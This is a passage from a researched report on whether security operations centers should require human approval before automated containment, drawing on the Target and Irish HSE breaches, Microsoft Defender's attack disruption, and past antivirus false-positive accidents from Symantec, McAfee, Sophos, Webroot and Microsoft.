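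Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed an alarm and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's FireEye system could also have deleted the malware automatically. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) quotes a Businessweek investigation in which two people who had audited the system's performance said that Target's security team had turned this function off. The security chief of another FireEye customer told Businessweek that this was not unusual. Alahmadi and colleagues also found that many SOCs avoid automatic actions because they don't trust the alarms.

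Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, quotes Businessweek's conclusion that the alarms came before any data left the network. This is true of the 30 November alarm. But according to the Senate report, the attackers began sending data on 2 December and sent it only during working hours, so the later alarms, around midnight, probably came a few hours too late to prevent the first theft.

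Automatic deletion might not have ended the intrusion, because the attackers controlled other machines and could have tried again. But it would at least have interrupted them, and deleting one file from one server causes little disruption compared with isolating the server. Turning the function off would have been defensible if someone had reliably answered the alarms.

### Ireland's health service, 2021

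Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, had more than 70,000 computers and other devices when a ransomware attack in May 2021 forced it to switch off all its IT systems. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, found that the HSE had not opened an investigation in response to several detections before the attack.

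| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 March | An employee opens a malicious Excel file, which gives the attacker control of one computer. |
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects two hacking tools, Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, on that computer. |
| 7 May | Antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike on six servers. |
| 10 May | A hospital finds malicious activity on a domain controller. |
| 12 May | Another hospital warns the HSE about malicious activity. |
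| 13 May | The HSE's antivirus provider emails its security team about threats that nobody has dealt with. |
| 14 May, 01:00 | The attacker starts the ransomware. |

The antivirus software did not block the threat it detected on 31 March because it was in monitor mode, which only records threats, according to Computing's *Irish health service missed several chances to stop devastating ransomware attack*. HHS, the US health department, adds that the software flagged more servers in the days after 7 May and that staff did not act properly on those alerts either.

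In monitor mode, a person had to make every decision, but the HSE had hardly anyone to do this. According to the technology news site The Stack, PwC found that the HSE had no monitoring capability that could effectively detect, investigate and respond to alerts across its systems. Its few information-security managers were busy checking the COVID-19 vaccination system.

The warning on 12 May came from Beaumont Hospital, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). A day later, one hospital and the Department of Health stopped attacks on their own networks, so it was possible to stop an attack with a similar warning.

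Isolating the first computer on 31 March would have caused very little disruption, even if the alert had been wrong. Isolating six servers in a health service was a harder decision, and it was reasonable to leave it to a person, who would have had almost a week to make it. Instead, the HSE had to disconnect everything on 14 May. Staff went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months.

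The delays at Target and the HSE lasted days or weeks. Faster approval software would have made little difference, because the people responsible at Target did not respond and the HSE had almost nobody assigned to respond.

### Ways to make approvals better

Better evidence can help people judge alerts, though showing them more of it doesn't always help. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an AI assistant that selects the most relevant information about an alert. Participants who saw only this selection were faster and judged 86.5% of alerts correctly, compared with 65.4% for those without the assistant.

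Of the participants who saw only the selection, 54% recognized the false positive, while nobody without the assistant did. Participants who saw the selection and all the other information did no better than those without an assistant, and none of them recognized the false positive. Judging by the percentages, each version had only about 13 participants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

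An AI system's explanations can also make people trust it too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. This suggests that LimaCharlie's question about a password-stealing tool should show the exact command and who ran it, rather than a persuasive paragraph about why it looks malicious.

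*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation, as Ghanem's definition of approval requires. None of the SOC experiments tested this. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made a judgment first, but wrong advice still changed some of their minds. Deciding first also takes time, so it makes more sense for containing a payment server than an office laptop.

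Layman and Roden's experiment suggests that sending fewer requests would save time, but how a team reduces them matters. The usual method is to write exclusions that silence known false positives, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that these accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exclusion for administrators who use procdump.exe could also hide an intruder who uses it. It is safer to keep the alert and remove the approval step for actions that do little harm when they are wrong, such as quarantining an ordinary file.

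A team can also plant test cases. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that injects simulated attacks into the traffic a SOC monitors, then compares the analysts' reports with what happened. The tool was tried on 124 students using either a well-configured or a poorly configured SOC. It measured the difference in accuracy between the two setups and did not report differences where there should have been none.

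The SAIBERSOC experiment supports using planted attacks to measure analysts, but it does not show that they improve analysts' performance. In an earlier experiment that Layman and Roden describe, people trained on alarms that were 52% real later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people trained on alarms that were 12% real. This gives some reason to hope that planted attacks could also improve performance, since they would similarly give analysts more practice with attacks, which they rarely see.

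### Measuring whether a gate works

To test an approval step, a team needs to include mistaken requests as well as simulated attacks. For example, the software could request approval to isolate a healthy server after an administrator runs a legitimate command there. If the analyst approves the request, the software would discard the order so that the server isn't actually isolated.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Sign that approval is a formality |
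|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong proposals approved | Plant requests about healthy machines | Analysts approve nearly all of them |
| Share of correct proposals denied | Plant simulated attacks | Analysts deny about as many of these as of the wrong proposals |
| Influence of the recommendation | Hide it from some analysts, as Bono did | Analysts approve many more wrong proposals when they can see it |
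| Unanswered requests | Count them by hour and day | Most requests at night or on weekends expire |
| Change over time | Repeat the tests late in shifts and after several months | Accuracy falls while approvals get faster |

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue by measures such as a decline in decision quality, for which each SOC sets its own limits. Bilal and colleagues recommend logging acceptances, modifications, rejections, overrides and emergency bypasses separately. If an analyst shortens a proposed isolation from a day to an hour, a log that records only "approved" would omit a useful correction.

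A few tests can't show that analysts reliably catch mistakes. If analysts reject all of ten planted mistakes, they could still be approving about a quarter of such mistakes overall. If they reject all of thirty, the plausible maximum approval rate falls to about 10%. A small team that plants one mistake a week would need more than half a year to run thirty tests, and would have to pool its analysts' results.

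Approvers' mistakes can turn a gate that would save money into one that loses it. Suppose the payment server's gate receives five requests a year, one of which is false. A perfect approver would prevent one wrongful isolation, saving $200,000, but the four real attacks would do $80,000 of damage while the requests awaited approval. The gate would therefore save $120,000 a year. With the error rates from Bono's trial, it would prevent an average of only $92,000 in losses from wrongful isolation, while delays and denied requests for real attacks would cost $224,000, for a net loss of $132,000 a year.

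## What happens when software contains first and people review afterwards?

With people on the loop, software contains first and a person checks afterwards. Automatic attack disruption, the feature of Microsoft's Defender security products that isolated the computer at QNET, works this way. It is on by default, including in Defender for Business, the version for small companies.

Defender's customers get automatic containment unless they take steps to prevent it. Other products often leave more of the decision to the customer. LimaCharlie's and Elastic's customers decide where to put approval gates, and Target reportedly switched off its FireEye system's automatic deletion.

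### How Defender decides to act

According to Microsoft, Defender first combines alerts from computers, accounts, email and online applications into one incident. It then identifies the computers and accounts that the attacker controls and contains them.

Suppose an employee receives a suspicious email, their account then signs in from an unfamiliar place, and a program running under that account starts copying passwords. Each event could be innocent, so a detector that watched for only one would raise many false alarms. All three in a row are much less likely to be innocent. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an independent analysis, gives the example of a developer with three remote sessions open. The developer looks much like an intruder moving between machines until the software also checks the account and email records.

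Defender takes containment actions when its confidence is 99% or higher. Microsoft defines this confidence as the detector's precision, measured on real customer data. Whether a detector can act therefore depends on its record across many organizations, not on a new estimate of how likely a particular alert is to be real.

Before releasing a detector widely, Microsoft runs it in audit mode, which normally means the software records the actions it would have taken without taking them. Experts and machine-learning models sort the detector's hits into real attacks and false positives. If the detector passes, Microsoft releases it to customers gradually while staff watch for anomalies around the clock. In effect, Microsoft's staff approve each detector once for all customers, and customers don't approve individual actions.

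### Containing a computer and isolating it

Microsoft uses the word "contain" in a narrow sense. When Defender contains a computer, other computers running Defender block communication with it. When it isolates a computer instead, the Defender software on that computer cuts the computer's connections.

| Action | Where it takes effect | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | On every other computer running Defender | Traffic between those computers and the suspect one |
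| Isolate a device (preview) | On the suspect computer | Nearly all its traffic, apart from Defender's own |
| Contain a user | On every computer running Defender | Sign-ins, file access and some network connections by that account |
| Disable a user | In the organization's account directory | Use of the account wherever that directory controls sign-in |
| Contain an address (preview) | On every computer running Defender | Traffic from a device that Defender does not manage |

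A break-in at a medical research lab in August 2023 shows why it helps to have the other computers on a network do the blocking. According to Microsoft, the attackers used a machine that did not run Defender to reset the password of a disused administrator account at about 4 a.m. on a Friday. Within minutes they were searching the network for shared files. They also opened a remote session on a database server, where they ran password-stealing tools and tried to interfere with the security software.

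That server did run Defender, which combined evidence from the server with the account's unusual behavior and contained the account. Computers across the lab then blocked the account from their shared files. Defender could not have isolated the attackers' own machine, which had no Defender software to carry out the order.

The approach also works when the attacker controls a domain controller. Such an attacker can re-enable a disabled account in the directory, but a containment policy takes effect on each computer separately. Containment does depend on having other computers nearby that run Defender. As trackr.live points out, containing a compromised laptop in a coffee shop achieves little until it returns to the office, whereas isolating it works immediately.

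Microsoft released a preview of automatic isolation in May 2026. If a computer is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days, then an administrator must issue the order again. Programs and addresses that a customer has exempted from manual isolation also stay reachable during automatic isolation. trackr.live advises customers to review those exemptions, since broad ones could leave an intruder a way to communicate.

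Automatic isolation still covered only workstations when Microsoft published the QNET case, and Microsoft did not mention extending it to servers in its November 2026 announcements. The feature also appears to still be in preview, since Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a compilation updated on 26 November, lists no general release.

### What Microsoft's accuracy and speed figures measure

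The most recent figures come from a November 2026 post in Microsoft's *defender news*. The 99.99% figure comes from an older Microsoft article, *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware*, which also gave a slower average time.

| Microsoft's figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or higher | Precision of the detectors that trigger containment | Attacks the detectors miss |
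| More than 99.99% | Confidence required before Defender disrupts a ransomware attack | How Microsoft calculated it |
| 30 seconds, previously three minutes | Average time to stop a ransomware attack | When the clock starts |
| 68,000 a month | Attacks disrupted | Actions taken against innocent users |
| 580,000 | Devices protected from encryption | How many the attackers would really have encrypted |

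If the 68,000 are all real attacks and 99% of disruptions are correct, Defender wrongly disrupts about 690 incidents a month. At 99.99%, it would wrongly disrupt about seven. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, since 99.99% is also "99% or higher", but Microsoft promises only the lower one in its current documentation, so customers should plan on 99%.

Even 99% precision is above the 91% threshold for the payment server with a perfect approver, but that figure is for all of Microsoft's customers together. A company whose administrators use an unusual remote-access tool every night could have much lower precision and take a long time to find out. By the standard used earlier for 91% precision, a customer would need about 300 correct actions in a row to confirm 99%, and a small company may see only a few actions a year.

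Precision also doesn't measure missed attacks. A detector that acts only on the most obvious intrusions could be right 99% of the time and still miss most other intrusions. Microsoft classifies the hits itself, partly with machine learning, and according to trackr.live, it has not published an overall false-positive rate for the deployed system.

The speed figures are hard to compare with actual incidents. At QNET, isolation took 128 seconds from the first alert. Microsoft reports that attackers at an engineering company in June 2023 tried to encrypt computers about half an hour after their activity began, and failed because Defender had already contained the account they were using. An average of 30 seconds probably covers only the last part of an attack like this.

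A better measure would be whether fewer attacks succeed. TechTarget quotes Microsoft's 2024 finding that the share of ransomware attacks reaching encryption had fallen threefold in two years. However, ransomware encounters had risen 2.75-fold in the latest year. If encounters had been flat the year before, the number of attacks reaching encryption would have fallen by only about 8%.

### An attack that continued for weeks

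Containing one account often leaves the attacker with others. Microsoft reports that an intruder who attacked a manufacturer with Akira ransomware took over an administrator account and created two more. Defender contained two of the three when the intruder first tried to run the ransomware on a domain controller. The intruder then signed in with the third and tried to encrypt other computers over the network. Defender contained that account too and restricted the domain controller's traffic, which blocked the encryption on computers that ran Defender.

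Microsoft describes a longer case in which the attacker had a large supply of accounts. The attacker broke into a public-sector organization in June 2025 through a flaw in a web server.

| Time | What the attacker did | What Defender did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Took full control of the web server and stole passwords from it | No containment reported |
| Within 24 hours | Copied the password database from a domain controller | No containment reported |
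| Afterwards | Gained access to the organization's mailboxes, then used a remote-control tool | Ended an administrator account's sessions and blocked the account |
| Weeks later | Returned with more tools and guessed passwords, reaching at least 14 servers | Repeatedly blocked the accounts in use |
| Second phase | Tried to steal more powerful accounts' passwords | Began blocking accounts before the attacker used them |
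| 28 July | Stopped | |

Defender's first reported action came after the attacker had copied the entire organization's passwords. Each later containment was correct, but the attacker could switch to another account. An approval gate would have made this worse by delaying each containment. The organization most needed people to replace the stolen passwords and remove the attacker's tools, but Microsoft says almost nothing about what its staff did during those weeks.

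The change in the second phase came from predictive shielding, a feature Microsoft was introducing at the time. When Defender detects password theft on a computer, the feature restricts powerful accounts whose passwords the thief has probably obtained, even if nobody has misused them yet. Microsoft credits it with wearing the attacker down. That is plausible, but the attacker had already been able to read everyone's email and may also have had less reason to continue.

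Predictive shielding makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Defender may correctly detect that somebody stole passwords from a server and still lock out an administrator whose account the thief would never have used. A count of correctly detected thefts would not show that lockout as a mistake. The lockout may well be justified, because waiting is extremely dangerous once an intruder has a powerful account.

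### From approving a clean-up to undoing it

Defender also has an older and less drastic kind of automation. After an alert, it inspects the computer's files, programs and settings, then proposes to remove or quarantine whatever it judges malicious. Customers can choose how much of this clean-up needs approval:

- **Full automation:** Defender carries out the clean-up without asking.
- **Semi-automation:** A person approves changes to all files, to files outside temporary folders, or only to files in core system folders.
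- **No automated response:** Defender neither investigates automatically nor proposes a clean-up.

Microsoft originally required approval for all files by default. It made full automation the default for organizations that joined from 16 August 2020. In February 2021, it also switched existing customers who had opted into previews, although they could change the setting back. Writing in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, Microsoft employee israelcohen (2021) gave three reasons for the change: malware detection had become more accurate, the investigation system had improved, and customers could now undo a clean-up. The ability to undo a clean-up therefore partly replaced prior approval.

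The post also reported that organizations with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those with lower levels of automation. If both groups had the same amount of malware, the second group left at least 29% of it in place. Some of it probably remained because clean-up requests expired unanswered.

The comparison is weak evidence that full automation is better overall. Organizations chose their own settings, and those that chose full automation may have differed in other ways. The comparison also counted only high-confidence malware, so it measured the benefit of acting automatically but not the main drawback, which is removing legitimate files. Still, quarantining a file by mistake usually does little harm, so the new default was reasonable even without good data.

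Attack disruption can do much more harm when it is wrong, yet the semi-automatic settings don't apply to it. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that customers can exempt accounts, addresses and groups of devices, but an exempted device group also loses automated investigation and clean-up. To turn attack disruption off entirely, a customer has to open a support case and explain why.

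### Is undoing an action real control?

An operator can undo a containment in a few clicks by opening the incident, selecting the computer or account, and releasing it, but they first have to know that Defender acted. The incident carries a tag and a highlighted notice, and Microsoft includes the tag in emails to staff who subscribe to them. If nobody is watching, operators may first learn of the containment from an employee who cannot work.

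That employee may not know what happened either. According to trackr.live, an isolated Windows computer displays a message about the lost connection, but Macs and Linux computers do not. The help desk could spend an hour looking for a network fault. Microsoft's *Exercise 07*, a training exercise on attack disruption, includes planning how to communicate with affected users, which is an easy way to shorten such outages.

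Reviewers can also accept a wrong "malicious" verdict, as about half of the analysts in Bono's trial did. Someone reviewing a containment has another reason to accept the verdict, because Microsoft warns that releasing a computer too early could let the attacker resume the attack.

One large advantage of reviewing over approving is that the reviewer has time to investigate. Once the software has isolated the computer, the reviewer can take ten minutes to phone the employee and check what the program was doing, and the intruder gains little from the delay. A slow review mainly harms people who did nothing wrong, so a SOC should first review the actions that interrupt the most work.

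If nobody reviews a case, the time limit on isolation keeps an employee from being cut off indefinitely, but it also reconnects a compromised computer. A one-hour limit would suit a staffed SOC but would be dangerous for an organization whose only IT person is away until Monday.

Some customers want evidence before they let the software act. In *Disable Defender for Identity Automation*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, mtcsb (2024) asked how to install one of the Defender products so that it only detects attacks, and could find only a list for exempting users one at a time. Opting out through a support case comes close, because it stops the automated actions while alerts about attack disruption continue. A customer could compare those alerts with its analysts' findings over a few months and then turn the actions on. The comparison could reveal a legitimate tool that regularly triggers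 the detectors, though it would not establish 99% precision.

In November 2026, Microsoft previewed vulnerability shielding, which restricts access to machines with a known flaw until staff install the patch. Before an attack, the software simulates the restrictions against 90 days of the organization's real activity, and a person must approve them. During an attack, Defender applies them without waiting for approval. Requiring approval only before an attack is sensible, because waiting does much less harm when nobody has broken in yet.

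Being able to undo an isolation is adequate control for an ordinary workstation, because the loss is a few hours of one person's work. It is much weaker control when the software disables a service account that processes payments, because customers' payments will already have failed by the time anyone re-enables the account. An organization that first hears of an action from the people whose work it stopped can decide only how long the interruption lasts. To prevent the interruption, the organization has to exempt the account beforehand and arrange for somebody to answer its alerts quickly.

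Undoing an action also requires an account that still works. In Defender for Business, only someone with the Security Administrator role can release a computer or re-enable a user, and a small company may have just one such person. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) mentions a SANS Institute warning that an attacker could, under certain conditions, use Defender to disable every user account. The company should therefore keep a closely guarded emergency administrator account that automation cannot disable and that at least two people can use.

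## What has it cost when security tools acted on false positives?

The most expensive false positives have come from detection rules that a security company sent to all its customers at once. Antivirus companies issue new rules daily or more often, and their software usually acts on them without asking anyone. If a rule wrongly matches a legitimate file, the software can remove that file from thousands of computers before anybody notices. (CrowdStrike's outage of July 2024 spread in a similar way, but its cause was a faulty update and not a false positive.)

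### The DigiCert certificates

Windows keeps a list of root certificates, which are digital files that identify the companies it relies on to vouch for websites and software. One of those companies, DigiCert, had a security incident in April 2026 and revoked 60 certificates that vouched for programs. Several were linked to a malware campaign called Zhong Stealer. On 30 April, Microsoft sent Defender a new rule to catch malicious certificates. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft wanted to protect customers quickly and made the rule too broad. The rule also matched DigiCert's genuine root certificates, and Defender deleted them on some computers.

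A computer without the right root certificate may reject genuine websites and programs. Microsoft had released a corrected rule by 4 May. That day, Hanspal (2026) told DigiCert's customers in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* that updating Defender should restore the certificates. Notebookcheck reports that this worked on computers that updated automatically. Administrators who restrict updates had to check for themselves, and some users still saw the false alert on a version newer than the one with the fix.

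Some organizations probably lost more through their own response than through the deletion. Underhill reports that they treated the alerts as real infections and rebuilt whole systems. The mistake was understandable, because certificate alerts often mean a serious compromise and DigiCert had just had a real incident. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) advises extreme care before deciding that an alert is false, since attackers work hard to make malicious files look legitimate. That is good advice for most alerts, but in this case it favored erasing healthy computers.

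### Lockouts, notifications and blocked links

The closest recent case to automated containment came over a weekend in April 2025, when Microsoft's Entra ID, which checks sign-ins for many organizations, locked users out of their accounts because their credentials had supposedly leaked. *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* reports Microsoft's explanation that its internal systems had mistakenly recorded some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in. Microsoft then invalidated those tokens as a precaution. Cybersecurity News' *Microsoft addresses Entra ID token logging issue, alerts to protect users* (2025) explains that this set off the leaked-credential alerts.

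One administrator quoted by Wancore said about a third of the organization's accounts were locked. Many customers blamed a new Microsoft feature that had appeared minutes earlier, and Microsoft gave customers differing explanations, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. An analyst asked to approve the lockouts would have had little chance of recognizing the mistake, because only Microsoft knew that the alerts came from its own clean-up.

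The usual remedy was a new password. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a suspected false positive but still recommends a password change. Changing one password takes a few minutes, but a help desk has far more work when a third of its accounts are locked on a Saturday.

Other recent false positives did less harm. In November 2025, Defender raised false alerts about powershell.exe and svchost.exe, two standard Windows programs. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) reports repeated notifications and possible webcam failures. Microsoft corrected its detection rules, and most computers received the correction automatically.

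On 2 September 2026, Microsoft Defender's Safe Links feature, which checks links in email and Teams messages, blocked links to Google searches for about seven and a half hours. Microsoft fixed the error on its own servers, so customers had no files to restore. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged Google search links* (2026), Microsoft is reviewing how it classifies web addresses. It has not disclosed how many people the error affected.

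### Accidents from 2007 to 2023

In May 2007, an update caused Symantec's Norton antivirus software to misidentify two Windows system files as a malicious program called Haxdoor. Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007) reports that the error affected certain Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP. The computers kept working until somebody restarted them, and then showed only a blue screen. Symantec released a correction quickly. According to Virus Bulletin's *Symantec sued for false positive* (2007), a lawyer in Guangdong sued the company for about $213.

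McAfee made a similar mistake on 21 April 2010. Its rule for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a also matched svchost.exe, the program that Defender would flag in 2025. In McAfee's case, the software removed or blocked the file, and computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. McAfee released the rule at 6 a.m. Pacific time, according to a company statement quoted in Krebs on Security (2010). It withdrew the rule within five hours.

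The faulty McAfee update affected 8,000 of the 25,000 computers in the University of Michigan's health system and medical school, and 2,500 of 6,000 at a hospital in Syracuse, according to The Independent's *Rogue McAfee update paralyzes PCs worldwide* (2010). IOL's *Anti-virus program causes global havoc* reports that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas.

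McAfee first said that the accident had affected less than 0.5% of its business accounts, but changed this to "a small percentage" after customers objected, according to CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap*. One commenter, from a company of 30,000 people, estimated a day's lost productivity at $5 million. If that is right, the loss averaged about $170 per employee. That is less than the $500 assumed earlier for isolating one workstation by mistake, but the total was much larger because the estimate covers the whole company.

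McAfee's tests missed the error because an employee had changed the test environment to match a government defense customer's and nobody changed it back, according to 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), an administrator's notes from a session with a McAfee engineer. McAfee promised three levels of testing and a list of system files that its software should recognize as safe. iTnews' *Businesses urged to test updates after McAfee glitch* reports that the company still released two faulty updates in 2012, one of which disabled its own antivirus software.

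On 19 September 2012, Sophos released a rule that matched programs for installing updates, including Sophos's own. Its South African partner estimated that the error affected 35% of Sophos users there. iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error* reports that an analyst had written the rule incorrectly and that a 12-step testing procedure failed to catch the error. Reviewers made mistakes, somebody misread the test results, and the test environments did not match. Sophos has since rerun all the tests whenever a system failure or critical error occurs during testing.

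A faulty Webroot rule was active for only 13 minutes on 24 April 2017. Webroot (2017) told customers the next day that the rule had classified good applications as malware and that the company's software had quarantined them. In Webroot's *W32.Trojan.Gen. False Positive Fix* (2017), a company that manages computers for other businesses said the downtime had cost its clients tens of thousands of dollars in total.

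The Defender accident of 13 January 2023 involved a rule meant to stop malicious code in Office documents. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that several updates made the rule match ordinary Windows shortcuts, which Defender then deleted. The applications still worked, but people could no longer open them from the Start menu or taskbar. Only customers who had set the rule to block mode rather than audit mode lost shortcuts. Microsoft's account does not give the number of affected computers.

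### Why repair takes longer than correcting the rule

In each of these cases, the company corrected the rule within hours or days. Repairing the computers could take much longer, especially if the faulty rule had disabled something needed to fix them.

| Accident | What made repair difficult | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec, 2007 | Windows no longer started | Replacing the files from a restore CD |
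| McAfee, 2010 | Computers had no network connection | Restoring the file at each computer |
| Sophos, 2012 | The program that installs corrections was in quarantine | Turning off scanning, updating, then clearing the quarantine |
| Webroot, 2017 | Correcting the rule did not release the files | Manual restoration, or a repair tool two days later |
| Defender, 2023 | Correcting the rule did not bring back the shortcuts | A script that recreated many of them |
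| Defender, 2026 | Some customers restricted updates | Automatic restoration after an update |

McAfee's customers used a central server to distribute new rules to all their computers. Bruneau (2010) reported in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that this server seemed to have spread the faulty rule faster, but could not undo it because the affected computers were offline. One reader expected to have to walk to 1,000 computers with a USB stick. If each repair took 15 minutes, the 8,000 computers at Michigan would have kept 50 technicians busy for a 40-hour week.

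If the same 8,000 failures had been spread evenly over four years, they would have come to five or six a day, which a help desk for 25,000 computers could probably handle. When they all happen in one morning, people can't count on borrowing a colleague's computer, because it may be broken too.

Sophos released a fix on the day of the accident, but many customers couldn't install it. Tullett (2012), in *Sophos false positive causes chaos*, adds that Sophos's central management tool couldn't release quarantined files on customers' computers. Two months later, some university computers had still not recovered, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012).

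### Quarantine or deletion

Quarantining a suspicious file is usually better than deleting it because quarantine keeps the original. In comments on *Sophos detecting itself as SHH/Updater-B* (Liston, 2012), a reader from a medical facility reported that Sophos, set to move or delete suspicious files, had deleted update programs from hundreds of computers, along with a file that the patient-records application needed. The application then crashed whenever staff tried to open it, which the reader considered a threat to patient safety. Softpedia's *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst, Other Factors* reports that Sophos planned to replace deletion with a quarantine from which customers could recover files.

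Recreating wrongly deleted files can take a lot of work, as it did after Microsoft Defender deleted Windows shortcuts in 2023. Microsoft's first recovery script covered only 33 applications and did not restore taskbar shortcuts, according to gHacks' *Microsoft Script to restore (some) deleted Windows shortcuts after Defender ASR incident*. Microsoft improved the script over the next ten days, partly by making it search Windows' backup copies for the deleted shortcuts.

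Deleting a file adds little protection over quarantining it, since a quarantined file can't run. Deletion does prevent someone from releasing real malware by mistake, but that benefit seems small compared with the harm of permanently losing a legitimate file.

Quarantining a file doesn't prevent the initial disruption. Windows fails without svchost.exe whether the file has been quarantined or deleted. The quarantined copy can also be lost. An angry customer might easily uninstall the security software and empty the quarantine, and Webroot had to warn its customers against both because either step would make the files unrecoverable.

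Restoring files one at a time is impractical for a large organization. In *W32.Trojan.Gen false positives*, a customer with more than 3,500 computers complained that Webroot's manual fix seemed to require a separate identifying code for every quarantined file. The best design therefore quarantines files and lets the vendor restore them on every affected computer at once. Defender's handling of the DigiCert certificates came closest to this.

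### Would an approval gate have helped?

If McAfee's software had asked an analyst before quarantining svchost.exe, the analyst might still have approved it. Some analysts would have known that Windows needs the program, but Krebs on Security notes that real malware often inserts itself into svchost, so recognizing the name would not have shown that the alert was false. People were looking at the alerts in the organizations that rebuilt healthy computers in 2026, and Bono's analysts often accepted wrong "malicious" verdicts too.

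A gate might still have worked by delaying the quarantine. Webroot's rule was active for 13 minutes and McAfee's for less than five hours, so many approval requests would still have been unanswered when the correction arrived. The software would have had to let the file run during the wait, because blocking svchost.exe would have disabled the computer anyway. Real malware would also have kept running during each wait, which is why the threshold formula favors quarantining an ordinary file at once.

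A narrower approval requirement makes more sense. The software could require approval before removing a Windows system file, or before quarantining the same file on more than 20 computers in an hour. A cap like this would have limited the damage in most of these accidents, even if the analyst could not tell whether the alert was real. The list of protected files that McAfee promised is less reliable because it covers only what somebody thought to include. In later accidents, security tools removed update programs, shortcuts and certificates.

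A customer can also test new rules before installing them everywhere. One of Bruneau's readers sent McAfee's rules to a group of computers first, and reported that this "has served us well". Because such tests use the customer's own settings, they can find errors that the vendor misses. According to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010), the McAfee error apparently occurred only when a scanning option that is off by default was turned on.

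Testing antivirus updates before installing them delays protection against new malware. *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* (Prince, 2010) quotes Jason Miller of the software company Shavlik, who warned that antivirus rules are extremely time-sensitive and that vendors typically release several sets a day. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research company Gartner, thought full testing of every update was unnecessary. He recommended waiting a few hours to see whether anyone else reported problems, or at least checking that a standard computer still restarted.

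404 Tech Support wrote that an accident like McAfee's had happened only once in about four years. At roughly one update a day, that is about one in 1,500 updates. Delaying each update by four hours would leave computers without the newest rules about a sixth of the time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many infections only the newest rules catch, a figure 404 Tech Support wanted McAfee to provide.

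Waiting for other customers to find the mistake also works only if some of them don't wait. If everybody delayed, they would all discover the error together, a few hours later. Vendors can avoid this by releasing each rule gradually, as Microsoft does with its attack-disruption detectors, and watching for unusual numbers of quarantined files. A gradual release tests the rule on customers' real computers, which the test environments at McAfee and Sophos did not match.

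Customers have no chance to test some rules. Webroot distributed its rule from a cloud service, according to TechTarget, and Microsoft made the Safe Links and Entra decisions on its own servers. Pescatore expected the McAfee accident to make many companies think twice about accepting cloud updates without checking them first. For companies that accept updates unchecked, only the vendor's checks can stop a faulty rule before it takes effect.

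### How often does this happen?

Independent laboratories test whether antivirus products wrongly flag clean files. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test March 2017* (2017) warns that no product is immune from false positives, though some produce more than others. These tests help compare how products handle ordinary files, but they are unlikely to catch a rare, disastrous update. A laboratory would have noticed Webroot's error only if it had been testing the software during or shortly after those 13 minutes.

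People in the industry disagree widely about how often security updates cause false positives. Someone quoted in CRN's *McAfee Releases Flawed Patch* said companies release rules that cause false positives "all the time". Jones, in *Microsoft Defender causes 'mass confusion' after legitimate apps trigger ransomware alerts*, called false positives from Defender updates "fairly rare". Both could be right if most mistakes affect a few obscure programs and only a handful disrupt whole organizations.

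News reports mostly cover large accidents, and even then the numbers can be unreliable. Estimates for the Symantec accident ranged from 7,000 computers to millions, according to Neowin's *Norton Antivirus targets Windows files on Chinese computers*. The low figure seems to come from a rival company's count of people who had contacted it for help. All four recent cases involve Microsoft, but this is weak evidence that its products make more mistakes, because Defender comes with Windows and an error can reach many people and easily attract attention.

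Small cases rarely make the news. In November 2026, a software developer posted *Official route to request Defender detection review* on Microsoft's forum after Defender quarantined two newly built programs. Microsoft's review site required a copy of each file, but the files were still in quarantine. The developer acknowledged that the programs had not been shown to be safe, so this may not have been a false positive.

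## Can attackers turn automated containment against its owner?

An attacker can cause a false positive on purpose. Containment software reacts to signs of an attack, such as a burst of wrong passwords or a few characters found in known malware, and anyone who can produce those signs can choose what the software acts against. The result is a self-inflicted denial of service, in which an organization's own defenses lock out its staff or delete its files.

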